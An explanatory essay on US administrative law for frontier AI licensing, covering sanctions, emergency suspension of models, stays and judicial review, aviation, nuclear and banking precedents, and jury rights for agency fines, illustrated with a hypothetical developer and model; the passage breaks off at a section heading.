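# Penalties, emergency orders and judicial review in frontier AI licensing

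## Licences, safety standards, penalties, emergency orders and judicial review

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation in which a company needs the government's permission to train or release one of the most capable AI models. These are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. Under several US laws and bills, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As of late 2026 the United States has no frontier AI licensing law, but it has many proposals, some state laws that don't require a licence, and long experience of licensing other dangerous things.

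Anyone drafting a frontier AI licensing law has to decide what happens to a developer that breaks the rules, how quickly an official can take a model that seems dangerous out of use, and who can reverse that decision if the danger turns out not to exist. The tools for handling these questions come from ordinary administrative law.

### Licences, reports and voluntary review

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, defines the term broadly to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". A bill can therefore create a licence without using the word, for example by barring a developer from releasing a model until an agency approves its test results.

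A duty to report, or to admit an auditor, leaves the decision to release with the developer. The agency can punish a missing or false report, but it has no power over the release. Under voluntary review, the developer can decline to take part without legal consequences. If the agency does nothing, the developer can release the model on its own schedule under either of these arrangements, but not under a licence.

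OpenAI has asked for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. If developers could still release a model after a bad result, this would be a reporting duty rather than licensing.

Other industries are already subject to the stricter arrangement. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own aircraft. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a similar approach for AI, modelled on drug approval, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

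### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump chose voluntary review in his White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump dropped an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, over worries that it would hold back American companies.

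Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. In *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) read this as an explicit prohibition of mandatory licensing. That seems too strong, because the sentence only controls how officials may interpret one section of one order. They cannot cite that section as their authority to demand a licence, but the sentence does not remove any power they already have under other statutes, and it cannot bind Congress.

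Critics of the order have concentrated on this gap. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote that the worry behind the June negotiations was that voluntary review would become de facto licensing. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed that this had happened. It said that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, a model made by Anthropic, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, also calls the system voluntary in name only, because the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's models out of public use. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims against the framework, which the administration had still not published as of mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

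The critics have a point about "de facto licensing", but a true licensing law obliges the agency to decide applications, and a developer can challenge a refusal in court. A developer that quietly complies with an official's request may have no decision to challenge. Nor can it rely on the June order, because section 5(c) disclaims any right that a private party could enforce against the government.

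In September the administration added a second voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, six technology companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to act on the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

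### Who writes the safety standards

An agency can punish a breach of safety standards only after someone has written them. "Published safety standards" can mean either requirements that a regulator writes for every developer, or a safety policy that each developer writes and publishes for itself and that the law can then require it to follow.

Letting developers write their own safety policies has advantages, because they know their systems better than any agency does and can revise a policy in weeks, while a regulator would need months or years to change a rule. But it also lets them control what counts as a violation. Suppose a company called Larkspur promises that outside experts will attack every new model for 60 days, and that it will withhold any model that helps them break into a protected network. It could instead promise to "conduct testing appropriate to the risk". Skipping the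 outside experts would plainly break the first promise but probably not the second. If broken promises lead to fines, a careful lawyer will recommend the vaguer promise, and the most candid developer in the industry will face the greatest legal risk.

When developers write their own safety policies, a legislature can limit the risk of weak ones by listing what every policy must contain or by letting an agency reject inadequate policies. Either step brings the standard closer to one the regulator writes. Without these measures, I think a developer-written standard too easily becomes a way to inform the public rather than a basis for punishment.

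Voluntary commitments may acquire some legal force even without a statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that commitments like the September accord can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that never signed. That would matter mainly in lawsuits after an injury, and it gives no official the power to fine a company for breaking the accord.

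### Sanctions, from mildest to harshest

A sanction is a penalty or restriction that an agency imposes on someone. Suppose that Congress has created a licensing agency, the Frontier Model Office, and that Larkspur holds a licence from it for a model called Heron, which earns $3 million a day. If Larkspur breaks a safety standard, the law might offer these responses:

1. A corrective order. Larkspur must fix the fault by a set date, for instance by repeating a botched security test. Heron stays in use.
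2. A fine. In regulatory law this is usually a civil penalty, meaning one that needs no criminal conviction. The law may set it per violation or as a share of the company's turnover.
3. A daily fine, which grows until the violation ends. At $1 million a day Larkspur would still come out $2 million ahead by carrying on, so the rate has to exceed what the violation earns.
4. Suspension of the licence. Heron goes offline until the Office lifts the suspension.
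5. Revocation. Larkspur loses the licence and has to apply for a new one, which the Office may refuse.
6. A criminal charge. A prosecutor brings it, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek prison for individuals.

The ranking is rough. A one-week suspension would cost Larkspur $21 million in sales, more than many fines, but a large enough fine could hurt more. The Administrative Procedure Act lists fines, seizures, suspensions and revocations among its sanctions without ranking them.

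Section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* allows an agency to impose a sanction only if the law authorises it and only within the agency's jurisdiction. If Congress authorises the Office to impose fines and revoke licences but not to suspend them, the Office cannot suspend a licence. Whether an agency may itself impose a fine without a jury is a separate constitutional dispute. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not make releasing an unsafe model a crime.

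### Why a fine cannot do the work of an emergency order

An agency can fine a developer only after investigating and showing that it broke a rule. The prospect of a fine may deter the next violation, and for many rules that is enough. A late report, for example, does little harm in the weeks before the agency imposes the fine.

Deterrence works less well against very large harms. Several US laws and bills define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes about 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in damage. A developer might be unable to pay for an accident of that size. It might also not know about the danger, and then the threat of a fine would not lead it to act. Fines can also be small relative to a developer's revenue. Heron, for example, takes in $1 million every eight hours.

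An emergency order restricts or stops a model before the ordinary procedure is complete. It need not depend on wrongdoing, since Larkspur could follow every rule and still find that Heron has a dangerous ability nobody had tested for. The ordinary procedure is deliberately slow, and under section 558 an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. This requirement does not apply in cases of wilful misconduct, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The safety exception allows emergency suspension, although constitutional due process still limits how long the agency can delay the hearing.

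Legislators can design emergency orders in two ways. An immediately effective order binds the developer when an official serves it, and any hearing or court review comes afterwards. A court-issued order binds the developer only once a judge grants it at the government's request. A developer with a safe model loses sales under an immediately effective order while it waits for a judge, whereas a dangerous model stays in use while the government waits for a court-issued order.

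### How a court reviews a suspension

Suppose an outside tester reports on Monday that Heron broke into a simulated water utility. The Office's statute lets it suspend any model that poses "an imminent risk of catastrophic harm". On Tuesday the Office suspends Heron with immediate effect, and on Wednesday Larkspur sues.

Heron does not come back online just because Larkspur has filed a case. Congress could write an AI statute so that filing automatically suspends the order, as it did for most people challenging deportation orders until 1996. Congress then reversed that default, as the Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009) explains, so a deportation order now stays in effect unless a court suspends it.

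Larkspur therefore asks for a stay, which is a court's suspension of an order while judges decide whether the order is lawful. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the official text at govinfo, lets the agency postpone its own action, and lets the reviewing court do so as far as necessary "to prevent irreparable injury". The *Nken* opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out the four factors that a court weighs:

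- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win the case;
- whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
- whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
- where the public interest lies.

The first two factors count most, and Larkspur must show more than a possible injury and more than a better-than-negligible chance of winning. The Court held that deportation is not always irreparable, because a person who wins can return. A judge might reason the same way about Heron, since Larkspur can switch the model back on. Larkspur would answer that its customers will have signed with a competitor by then and that it cannot recover the lost sales from the government. Courts disagree about how much weight to give unrecoverable financial losses. When the government is the opposing party, the last two factors merge into one, and here the tester's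 report weighs heavily against Larkspur. In *Nken* the Court remarked that the public interest in carrying out a deportation may be greater when the person is particularly dangerous, and a judge could easily apply that reasoning to a dangerous model.

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made before final judgment, that forbids or requires conduct while the case continues. It resembles a stay, but a stay would suspend Tuesday's order and so let Heron run again, while an injunction would command the Office itself, for example not to press cloud companies to cut Heron off. Courts ask much the same four questions for both, and the applicant has the burden of persuasion, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the ruling at Leagle's *On Application for Injunctive Relief*. That burden is a large part of the difference between the two designs of emergency order. The developer is the applicant and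 must persuade the judge after an immediately effective order, while the government must do so where the law requires a court to issue the order.

If the judge refuses the stay, the court still has to decide whether the suspension was lawful. Section 706 requires it to review "the whole record", meaning the material the agency had when it made its decision. For Heron, this would be the tester's report, the Office's notes and anything Larkspur had submitted by Tuesday. In an emergency the record may contain little evidence, and Larkspur cannot count on adding new expert evidence later.

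Under the usual standard, a judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". She reviews the agency's reasoning, not whether she would have suspended Heron herself. In a 1979 hospital case that Alexi quotes, a federal appeals court said the standard frees judges from the difficult work of weighing evidence and respects the agency's expertise. The Office could still lose if, for example, Larkspur's test logs contradicted the tester and the Office never explained why it disbelieved the logs.

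Section 706 also provides for trial de novo in the limited cases where the facts are subject to it. The judge then hears witnesses and decides for herself whether Heron is dangerous. This protects a developer much better against a careless agency, but it takes longer and leaves a technical judgement about AI to someone who may never have made one. At a formal agency hearing, the burden of proof normally falls on whoever proposes the order, here the Office, whereas in court the challenger generally has to show that the agency went wrong.

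Courts review questions of law under a different rule. Suppose the Office reads "imminent" as "within the next two years". Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, a court that found the word ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the court preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give the agency's view some weight, depending on how thorough and consistent it is, but they may not defer to it merely because the text is unclear. Two years is a strained reading of "imminent", and Larkspur's best argument is probably about that reading rather than the test data.

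Under *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can also delegate discretion to an agency, with courts enforcing the limits of the delegation. Larkspur would find it much harder to attack a statute that let the Office suspend any model "that the Office reasonably determines to be dangerous". Drafting therefore matters a good deal for a new AI regulator, because judges now interpret vague wording that *Chevron* would once have let the agency use to expand its power.

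If the judge agrees with Larkspur about "imminent" and sets the suspension aside ten weeks after it began, Heron will already have lost $210 million in revenue. Review is prompt enough here only if it can undo a wrongful order before most of the damage is done, but neither section 705 nor section 706 gives the court a deadline.

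## Emergency orders in aviation, nuclear power and banking

The agencies that oversee aircraft, nuclear plants and banks can each put a safety order into force before a hearing. They differ in who reviews the order afterwards and how soon. Congress can set the deadline that sections 705 and 706 lack, but of these three fields it has done so only for aviation, where the reviewer has a fixed number of days to decide whether the emergency was real.

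### Aviation: a ruling within five days

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations work under certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the FAA suspend or revoke a certificate after an investigation, if air safety and the public interest require it. Normally the holder learns the charges and can answer them before the FAA acts. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and the appeal automatically suspends the FAA's order. Congress abolished this kind of automatic stay for deportation.

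In an emergency, the FAA must still give the certificate holder its reasons, but it need not wait for an answer. The order takes effect at once if the FAA advises the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that an emergency exists and that safety requires immediate effect. The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that before April 2000, no administrative body could review that finding. The holder could only wait for the main appeal, which the Board had 60 days to decide. Congress then added a faster, separate challenge to the emergency finding. The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to file a petition, and the Board has five days from the filing to rule on it. If the Board finds no emergency, the holder gets its certificate back while the main appeal continues.

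The eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2003), part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets out the procedure. Suppose that on a Friday the FAA grounds a small charter airline, Tern Air, alleging that it carried passengers in an aircraft with a cracked wing. Tern has until Tuesday to petition the Board, because weekends don't count towards the deadline. The petition can be a simple letter with affidavits attached, but the Board will dismiss it if Tern doesn't enclose a copy of the order. The FAA then has two days to reply. An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, decides without a hearing by the following Tuesday, 11 days after the grounding.

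The judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether a stay would likely compromise aviation safety during the appeal. Tern therefore gains little at this stage by denying that the wing was cracked. It would do better to show that it has scrapped the aircraft. The judge must allow such evidence where appropriate, because it concerns the emergency rather than the original violation.

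Neither side can appeal this ruling to the members of the Board. In its 2003 final rule, the NTSB said that several layers of review would be difficult to fit into five days and that its experience until then did not suggest a need for them. This is the agency's opinion of its own judges, and it leaves out how often petitions succeed. That rate matters as much as the deadline, because a quick ruling does little for a certificate holder if the FAA nearly always wins.

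The main case also runs on a fast timetable. Tern has ten days to appeal against the order itself, although a petition also counts as an appeal. The hearing must take place within 30 days of the appeal, and here the FAA loses the benefit of the assumption, because its findings of fact do not bind the Board. The law judge announces a decision at the end of the hearing. The losing side then has two days to give notice of an appeal to the Board's members and five more to file its brief, and the other side has seven days to respond. If every step takes the full time allowed, these steps use 44 of the 60 days and leave the Board 16. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* notes that Tern can give up the fast timetable if it needs longer to prepare. If Tern lost its petition, however, it stays grounded in the meantime.

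Either side can go to court only after the Board issues its final order. They have 60 days to ask for review, and the court must accept the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. An appeal often takes more than a year, according to Shackelford's *A Request to Stay an NTSB Order Must Be Timely*, a law firm's note. The Board's order takes effect in the meantime unless the holder obtains a stay. The Board's separation from the FAA is therefore very important, because the Board provides the only prompt review most holders will get.

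### Nuclear power: immediate effect, with no date for a ruling

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the use of radioactive materials. Under the procedure in section 2.202 of its regulations, the eCFR's *Orders*, it can suspend a licence because of an alleged violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other sufficient facts. The NRC can therefore act against a licensee that has followed every rule, as the Office might need to do with Larkspur.

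After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues an order, the licensee ordinarily has 20 days to answer under oath and to demand a hearing. The Commission can make an order take effect immediately only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful, and it must state its reasons.

A licensee can file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect when it files its answer or sooner. It has to argue that the order, including the need for haste, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence, and it must attach its own evidence. The NRC's staff have five days to respond. A presiding officer, who runs the hearing, may call live witnesses if they would help, but neither side can use subpoenas or make the other hand over documents for that testimony.

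The licensee must produce evidence first, but the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to make this division clear. This rule is more favorable to the licensee than the rule in court, where Larkspur would bear the burden of persuasion. But "adequate evidence" looks like a low standard, since the regulation contrasts it only with suspicion, unfounded allegations and error.

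The weakness of this process is delay. The presiding officer must rule "expeditiously", which could mean a week or two months, and cannot suspend the order while considering the motion. If the licensee wins, the ruling goes to the Commission, the body that issued the order, and has no effect until the Commission acts on it. If the licensee loses, the ruling counts as the agency's final action on immediate effect, and the licensee can challenge it in court without waiting for the full hearing.

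When the NRC proposed this motion, it argued that an accelerated hearing struck a proper balance between private and governmental interests. That may be true for a reactor, which can run for decades and sell power to the same grid when it restarts, but it is less convincing for an AI model whose customers can switch to a competitor within hours.

### Banking: ten days to go to court

A bank that challenges an emergency order goes straight to a judge, without an internal review first. Bank regulators issue these orders under section 1818(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code. The regulator begins an ordinary case by serving a notice of charges. It can then add a temporary cease-and-desist order if it determines that, before the case ends, the conduct is likely to make the bank insolvent, significantly reduce its assets or earnings, weaken its condition or otherwise prejudice its depositors.

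This definition of an emergency is useful because it compares how soon the harm would occur with how long the procedure takes. If a bank has a serious problem that will take three years to hurt anyone, the ordinary procedure is fast enough. An AI statute could apply the same test to whether Heron is likely to cause serious harm before the Office can finish a hearing. That is easier to argue about than whether the harm is "imminent".

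The order binds the bank once it is served and lasts until the ordinary case ends, unless a court intervenes. It can also require the bank to take steps such as selling a loan, cancelling a contract or hiring qualified staff. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1992) called these orders "astonishingly broad" and confirmed that the regulator in that case need not hold a hearing before issuing one.

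A bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to set aside, limit or suspend an emergency order under section 1818(c). Because the court can limit the order, a judge who thinks the regulator has gone too far can keep the parts that make sense. The section sets no deadline for the judge's ruling, so even a bank that applies on the second day may have to wait. Congress gave farm lenders and housing-finance companies the same ten-day route in separate provisions of the U.S. Code.

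If a bank ignores a temporary order, the regulator has to ask the district court to enforce it, and the court must do so if it finds that the bank disobeyed. The same judge can receive both that request and a request to set the order aside. Roberts's *Memorandum Opinion* describes a case in which a man asked the court to set aside parts of an order from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), while the FDIC asked the court to enforce the order.

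Section 1818(c) gives bank regulators a narrower power that would suit AI well. If a bank's books are so incomplete that the regulator cannot determine its financial condition, the regulator may order the bank to repair them and stop whatever caused the gaps, without having to show that the bank is about to fail. Suppose that Larkspur has lost half of its security test logs for Heron. With a similar power, the Office could order Larkspur to rerun the tests because nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous.

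Regulators also have to justify the severity of their orders. In a decision that law.co reproduces, a court sent an immediate suspension back to the FDIC. The agency had barred a person from the affairs of every federally insured bank without giving a reasoned explanation or saying why a lesser measure, such as a temporary cease-and-desist order, would not have been enough. If courts treated AI the same way, the Office would have to explain why it took Heron offline when it could have blocked the model's access to hacking tools.

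### When the Constitution allows a hearing to come later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. A licence that the government can revoke only for cause is usually property in this sense. Due process normally requires a hearing before the loss, but emergency orders in all three industries rely on an exception.

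The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping a man's disability benefits. A court weighs three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Two later cases applied this kind of reasoning to suspensions, one from horse racing and one from banking.

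In June 1976 a harness racehorse tested positive for a drug after a race at Monticello Raceway in New York. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had either drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly. He denied it and passed two lie-detector tests, but the state suspended his licence for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but the statute set no date for one, gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout.

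The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) that the state could suspend Barchi before giving him a full hearing. The state had probable cause, and an expert's statement about the test was reliable enough at that stage, even though nobody had cross-examined the expert. Barchi had also had 16 days' notice and more than one chance to give investigators his side. But the Court found the later hearing constitutionally inadequate because he was as likely as not to serve all 15 days of his suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the state had offered no reason for delay. Four justices took a stricter view in a separate opinion, writing that a full hearing must come either before the suspension or immediately after it, while the person can still avoid the harm.

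Nine years later the Court accepted a much longer wait. A federal grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the FDIC and to his bank. The FDIC suspended him under section 1818(g), a separate power over bank officials who face criminal charges. That section required a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after the hearing, so he could wait up to 90 days for a decision. The FDIC scheduled his hearing for 19 days after his request, but he sued before it took place, and a district judge blocked the suspension.

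The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FDIC in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988). It applied the three factors to the delay: the importance of the private interest and the harm the delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong. The Court agreed that Mallen's job mattered a great deal, but the indictment had already damaged his reputation, and the public had an interest in a careful decision. Above all, a grand jury independent of the FDIC had found probable cause of a crime. Congress had expected suspensions of indicted bankers to be "virtually routine", so a mistaken one was unlikely.

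After *Mallen*, an agency still cannot assume that a 90-day delay is lawful. The Court said a delay that long would be justified in many cases, "perhaps most", where there is an important public interest and something keeps the risk of error low. It also noted that oral testimony might be essential in some hearings, although the Constitution does not guarantee it in all of them. The length of the delay is not the only factor, since a 15-day suspension failed in *Barchi* while a possible 90-day wait survived in *Mallen*. Barchi's hearing might have come too late to help him, whereas Mallen's could still have ended his suspension.

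### Heron under the three factors

In the Heron example, the suspension came on a Tuesday, one day after an outside tester reported that the model had broken into a simulated water utility. Larkspur stands to lose mainly money, with $3 million in sales lost each day and $270 million over a 90-day wait. That is a weaker claim than a person's livelihood, which the Court has repeatedly treated as serious, but a company with only one product could make a similar argument. The suspension might also be the first that Heron's customers hear of any danger, whereas Mallen's indictment had already hurt his reputation before the FDIC acted.

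The government's interest is at its strongest here. If states may act quickly to keep harness racing honest, a federal agency can surely do so to protect a city's water. The Office therefore probably doesn't have to hold a hearing before it suspends Heron, provided it has credible evidence. It would still be wise to telephone Larkspur on Monday night to hear its explanation, since the Court gave some weight to Barchi's informal chances to respond.

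The risk of error is the hardest factor for the Office. A racing official's expert word about a urine test was enough to begin Barchi's suspension, and the Office's outside tester plays a similar role. But laboratories know how to identify a positive urine test, whereas the significance of a simulated break-in may depend on how closely the simulation matched a real utility, whether the tester gave the model hints, and whether an ordinary hacker with free software could have done the same thing. One report on those questions is much weaker evidence than a grand jury's finding. A court might therefore allow the suspension but not let the Office take 90 days over the hearing.

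The Office could improve its position by having a second laboratory, chosen in advance and independent of both sides, repeat the test within a few days. A confirmed result would lower the risk of error and help justify a longer wait. If the second laboratory could not reproduce the break-in, the Office would have a reason to lift the order before it lost in court.

Short suspensions need particular care because they can end before the licensee gets a hearing. If the statute promises a hearing within 30 days and the Office suspends Heron for 14 days while it investigates, Larkspur would lose $42 million and have its model back before anyone heard its case, which is close to what went wrong in *Barchi*. The aviation petition deals with this better than a faster full hearing would, because it is limited to one question, which can be decided in days. On Tern's timetable, Larkspur would lose at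 most $33 million before the first ruling.

### How far the comparison holds

These procedures work partly because the agencies know their subjects. The NTSB interim rule that first governed the aviation petition, reprinted by vLex as *Practice and procedures*, lists conduct that ordinarily justifies emergency action: refusing a drug test, flying while impaired or during a suspension, and showing grossly inferior technical qualifications. A law judge can decide a petition in five days by assuming the alleged facts are true, because hardly anyone disputes that a pilot who flew drunk is dangerous.

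Larkspur might agree with the regulator on every fact about Heron and still dispute the danger, arguing that breaking into a simulated utility proves little about real ones. After assuming the facts, the law judge would still have to decide whether they show a danger, which is the hardest part of the case, with no hearing and no list of settled examples. An AI version of the petition would probably need a technically trained reviewer, and perhaps a short hearing with experts from both sides. The review might then take ten days instead of five.

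Settled rules also have constitutional value. In a case about Illinois driving licences, as summarised at law.co, the Court took the view that a state need not hold a hearing before suspending a licence if objective rules guide the decision and a full hearing follows. Counting traffic convictions leaves little room for error, but deciding whether a model has a "dangerous capability" leaves plenty, at least until the Office publishes the tests it will use and the results that will trigger an order.

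Banking regulators also have the advantage of regular examinations, which rate a bank's assets, management, earnings and liquidity. The regulator can treat a poor rating that the bank fails to correct as an unsafe practice. In a crisis, it has years of results to compare with the new evidence. A new Frontier Model Office might be examining Larkspur for the first time on the day it issued the order. Routine inspections under the licence would reduce this problem, though they would take several years to build a comparable history.

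The scale of disruption also differs. If Tern is grounded, passengers can use other airlines, and many temporary banking orders change one practice while the bank stays open. Suspending Heron cuts off every customer at once, including a hospital that may have built its appointment system around it. The power to limit an order is therefore worth copying, since a judge could keep Heron away from network tools and let the hospital carry on booking patients. Neither kind of order works if Larkspur has already published the model for anyone to download, because Larkspur cannot recall the copies.

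AI regulation need not wait for decades of experience before it can use emergency orders, since the older regimes did not begin with their present safeguards. The FAA's emergency power dates from a 1958 statute, but Congress added review of the emergency finding only in 2000. A 1966 law on indicted bankers gave them no hearing. A court found that unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress added the hearing two years later. A regulator with little experience will make more mistakes, which makes early review more important. But the reviewer will also lack experience, which a strict deadline cannot fix.

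## Whether an agency may impose a fine itself: the SEC and FCC cases

The Constitution allows an agency to suspend a licence before a hearing in an emergency, but it places stricter limits on fines. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. In 2024 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop a federal agency from imposing fines for fraud on its own authority.

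The government can seek a fine by an administrative route or a judicial one. Suppose Larkspur skipped the 60 days of outside testing it had promised for Heron, and the Office wants $20 million. On the administrative route, the Office's staff bring the charge, an official inside the Office hears it, and the Office orders Larkspur to pay. Larkspur can appeal, but the appeal court has no jury and mostly accepts the Office's findings of fact. On the judicial route, government lawyers sue Larkspur in a federal trial court. They must prove to a judge, or to a jury if Larkspur wants one, that Larkspur skipped the tests, and Larkspur owes nothing until the court orders it to pay.

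### SEC v. Jarkesy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments, accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. It brought the case before an in-house judge rather than in court, and ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a civil penalty of $300,000. Jarkesy argued that he had a right to a jury, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

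The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the Court's reasoning. The Court first asked whether the SEC's case was "legal in nature", meaning the kind of case that courts of law once heard with juries. Courts of equity, which sat without juries, typically issued injunctions and other non-monetary orders. The remedy mattered most, and a civil penalty made the case legal in nature because it punishes the wrongdoer instead of restoring what the victim lost. The type of claim confirmed this, because securities fraud is closely related to common-law fraud, a claim that judges developed long before Congress regulated investments.

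The SEC could still have won under the "public rights" exception, which lets Congress assign some disputes to an agency without a jury. The Court has never fully defined the exception, but it covers some historic categories, including tax collection, immigration, public benefits and patents. The Court had also applied it to newer duties with no common-law equivalent, such as the workplace safety rules in a 1977 case. The majority held that securities fraud was too close to common-law fraud to qualify. It added that the exception has no basis in the Constitution's text and that courts must apply it with care.

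Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the earlier cases allowed Congress to send the government's own statutory claims to an agency. She warned that the ruling cast doubt on more than 200 statutes under which dozens of agencies impose civil penalties.

### The fines over location data

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies. Until 2019 the big mobile carriers sold their customers' locations, through middlemen, to businesses such as roadside assistance firms. In 2018 news reports revealed that the carriers had poor control over who used the data. One buyer, Securus, let police officers look up phone locations, though they were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document before each search. A Missouri sheriff reportedly got locations by uploading irrelevant documents.

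The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and issued its final orders in 2024. It fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile, $12 million. The totals depended heavily on how the FCC counted violations. Wireless Estimator's *'Tracking device' ruling* reports that the FCC treated each carrier's relationship with each outside company as a separate, continuing violation. The Communications Act caps the fine for each continuing violation, so counting more violations raises the maximum total. An AI bill also needs to specify how to count violations. If Larkspur sells an untested model to 40 hospitals, the maximum fine could be 40 times higher if the law counts violations by customer rather than by test.

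All four carriers paid, then asked appeals courts to cancel the orders, and the courts reached different conclusions. The Fifth Circuit ruled for AT&T in April 2025. According to Communications Daily (2025), it rejected the FCC's argument that the case fell under the public rights exception, because common-law suits presumptively concern private rights and belong in court. The Fifth Circuit did not think a later trial cured the problem, since by then the FCC had already found the facts and set the punishment. The D.C. Circuit upheld the T-Mobile and Sprint fines in August, and the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's in September, both because they thought the chance of a later jury trial was enough.

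### The Supreme Court's ruling in 2026

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, decided on 4 June 2026, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FCC, but on the ground that its orders had never required anyone to pay. A company that receives an order need not act on it. The FCC may then refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which may choose to sue within five years of the date of the order. If it sues, the company gets a trial de novo, in which the court disregards the FCC's findings and the jury "gets the last word".

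Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to several other features of the statute. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets. It charges no interest on an unpaid fine and no penalty for refusing to pay, and it cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in later proceedings. It may look again at the underlying facts in those proceedings, but the company can contest them afresh. The SEC, by contrast, could take Jarkesy's penalty out of his wages or tax refund, and if it went to court to collect, no jury would consider whether he had broken the law.

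The carriers replied that the choice was unfair because they could either pay the fine and get an appeal without a jury, or refuse and have their reputations suffer while they waited for a trial that might never come. The Court answered that an indictment or a civil complaint can also damage a reputation before any trial, and that nobody thinks this violates the right to a jury.

Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with this account of the law for the future but thought it unjust to apply it to carriers that had paid in 2024. In its orders, the FCC had told them to pay within 30 days and had asserted that such fines needed no jury. Some courts hearing collection suits had refused to consider challenges to the FCC's reading of the law, and the carriers said no carrier had ever had a jury trial in such a suit. Thomas's description of the carriers' position in 2024 is hard to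 rebut, and the majority did not really try to rebut it. The majority left open whether the carriers could get their money back.

That question is still in the courts. The Supreme Court sent AT&T's case back to the Fifth Circuit, where AT&T has asked for a refund. Neenan's *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (2026) reports that the FCC opposed the request in September, arguing that a court could not order a refund on the ground that the company was misled. Verizon asked the justices to reconsider its own case so that it could seek a refund too, but they refused on 17 August, according to the docket for *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025). T-Mobile and Sprint have a petition pending, in which they also ask whether courts should count the violations for themselves. It is scheduled for the justices' private conference on 4 December, according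 to the docket for *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

The ruling gives a company with a good defence much less reason to pay first. But the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, overstates the effect when it says that the FCC won the case but had its power to fine "effectively neutered". In Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon, T-Mobile Want Refunds on Location Data Fines* (2026), telecoms lawyers said that the Department of Justice will probably back the FCC over large fines, and that companies find it hard to defy a regulator on which their business depends.

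### Which AI violations would need a jury

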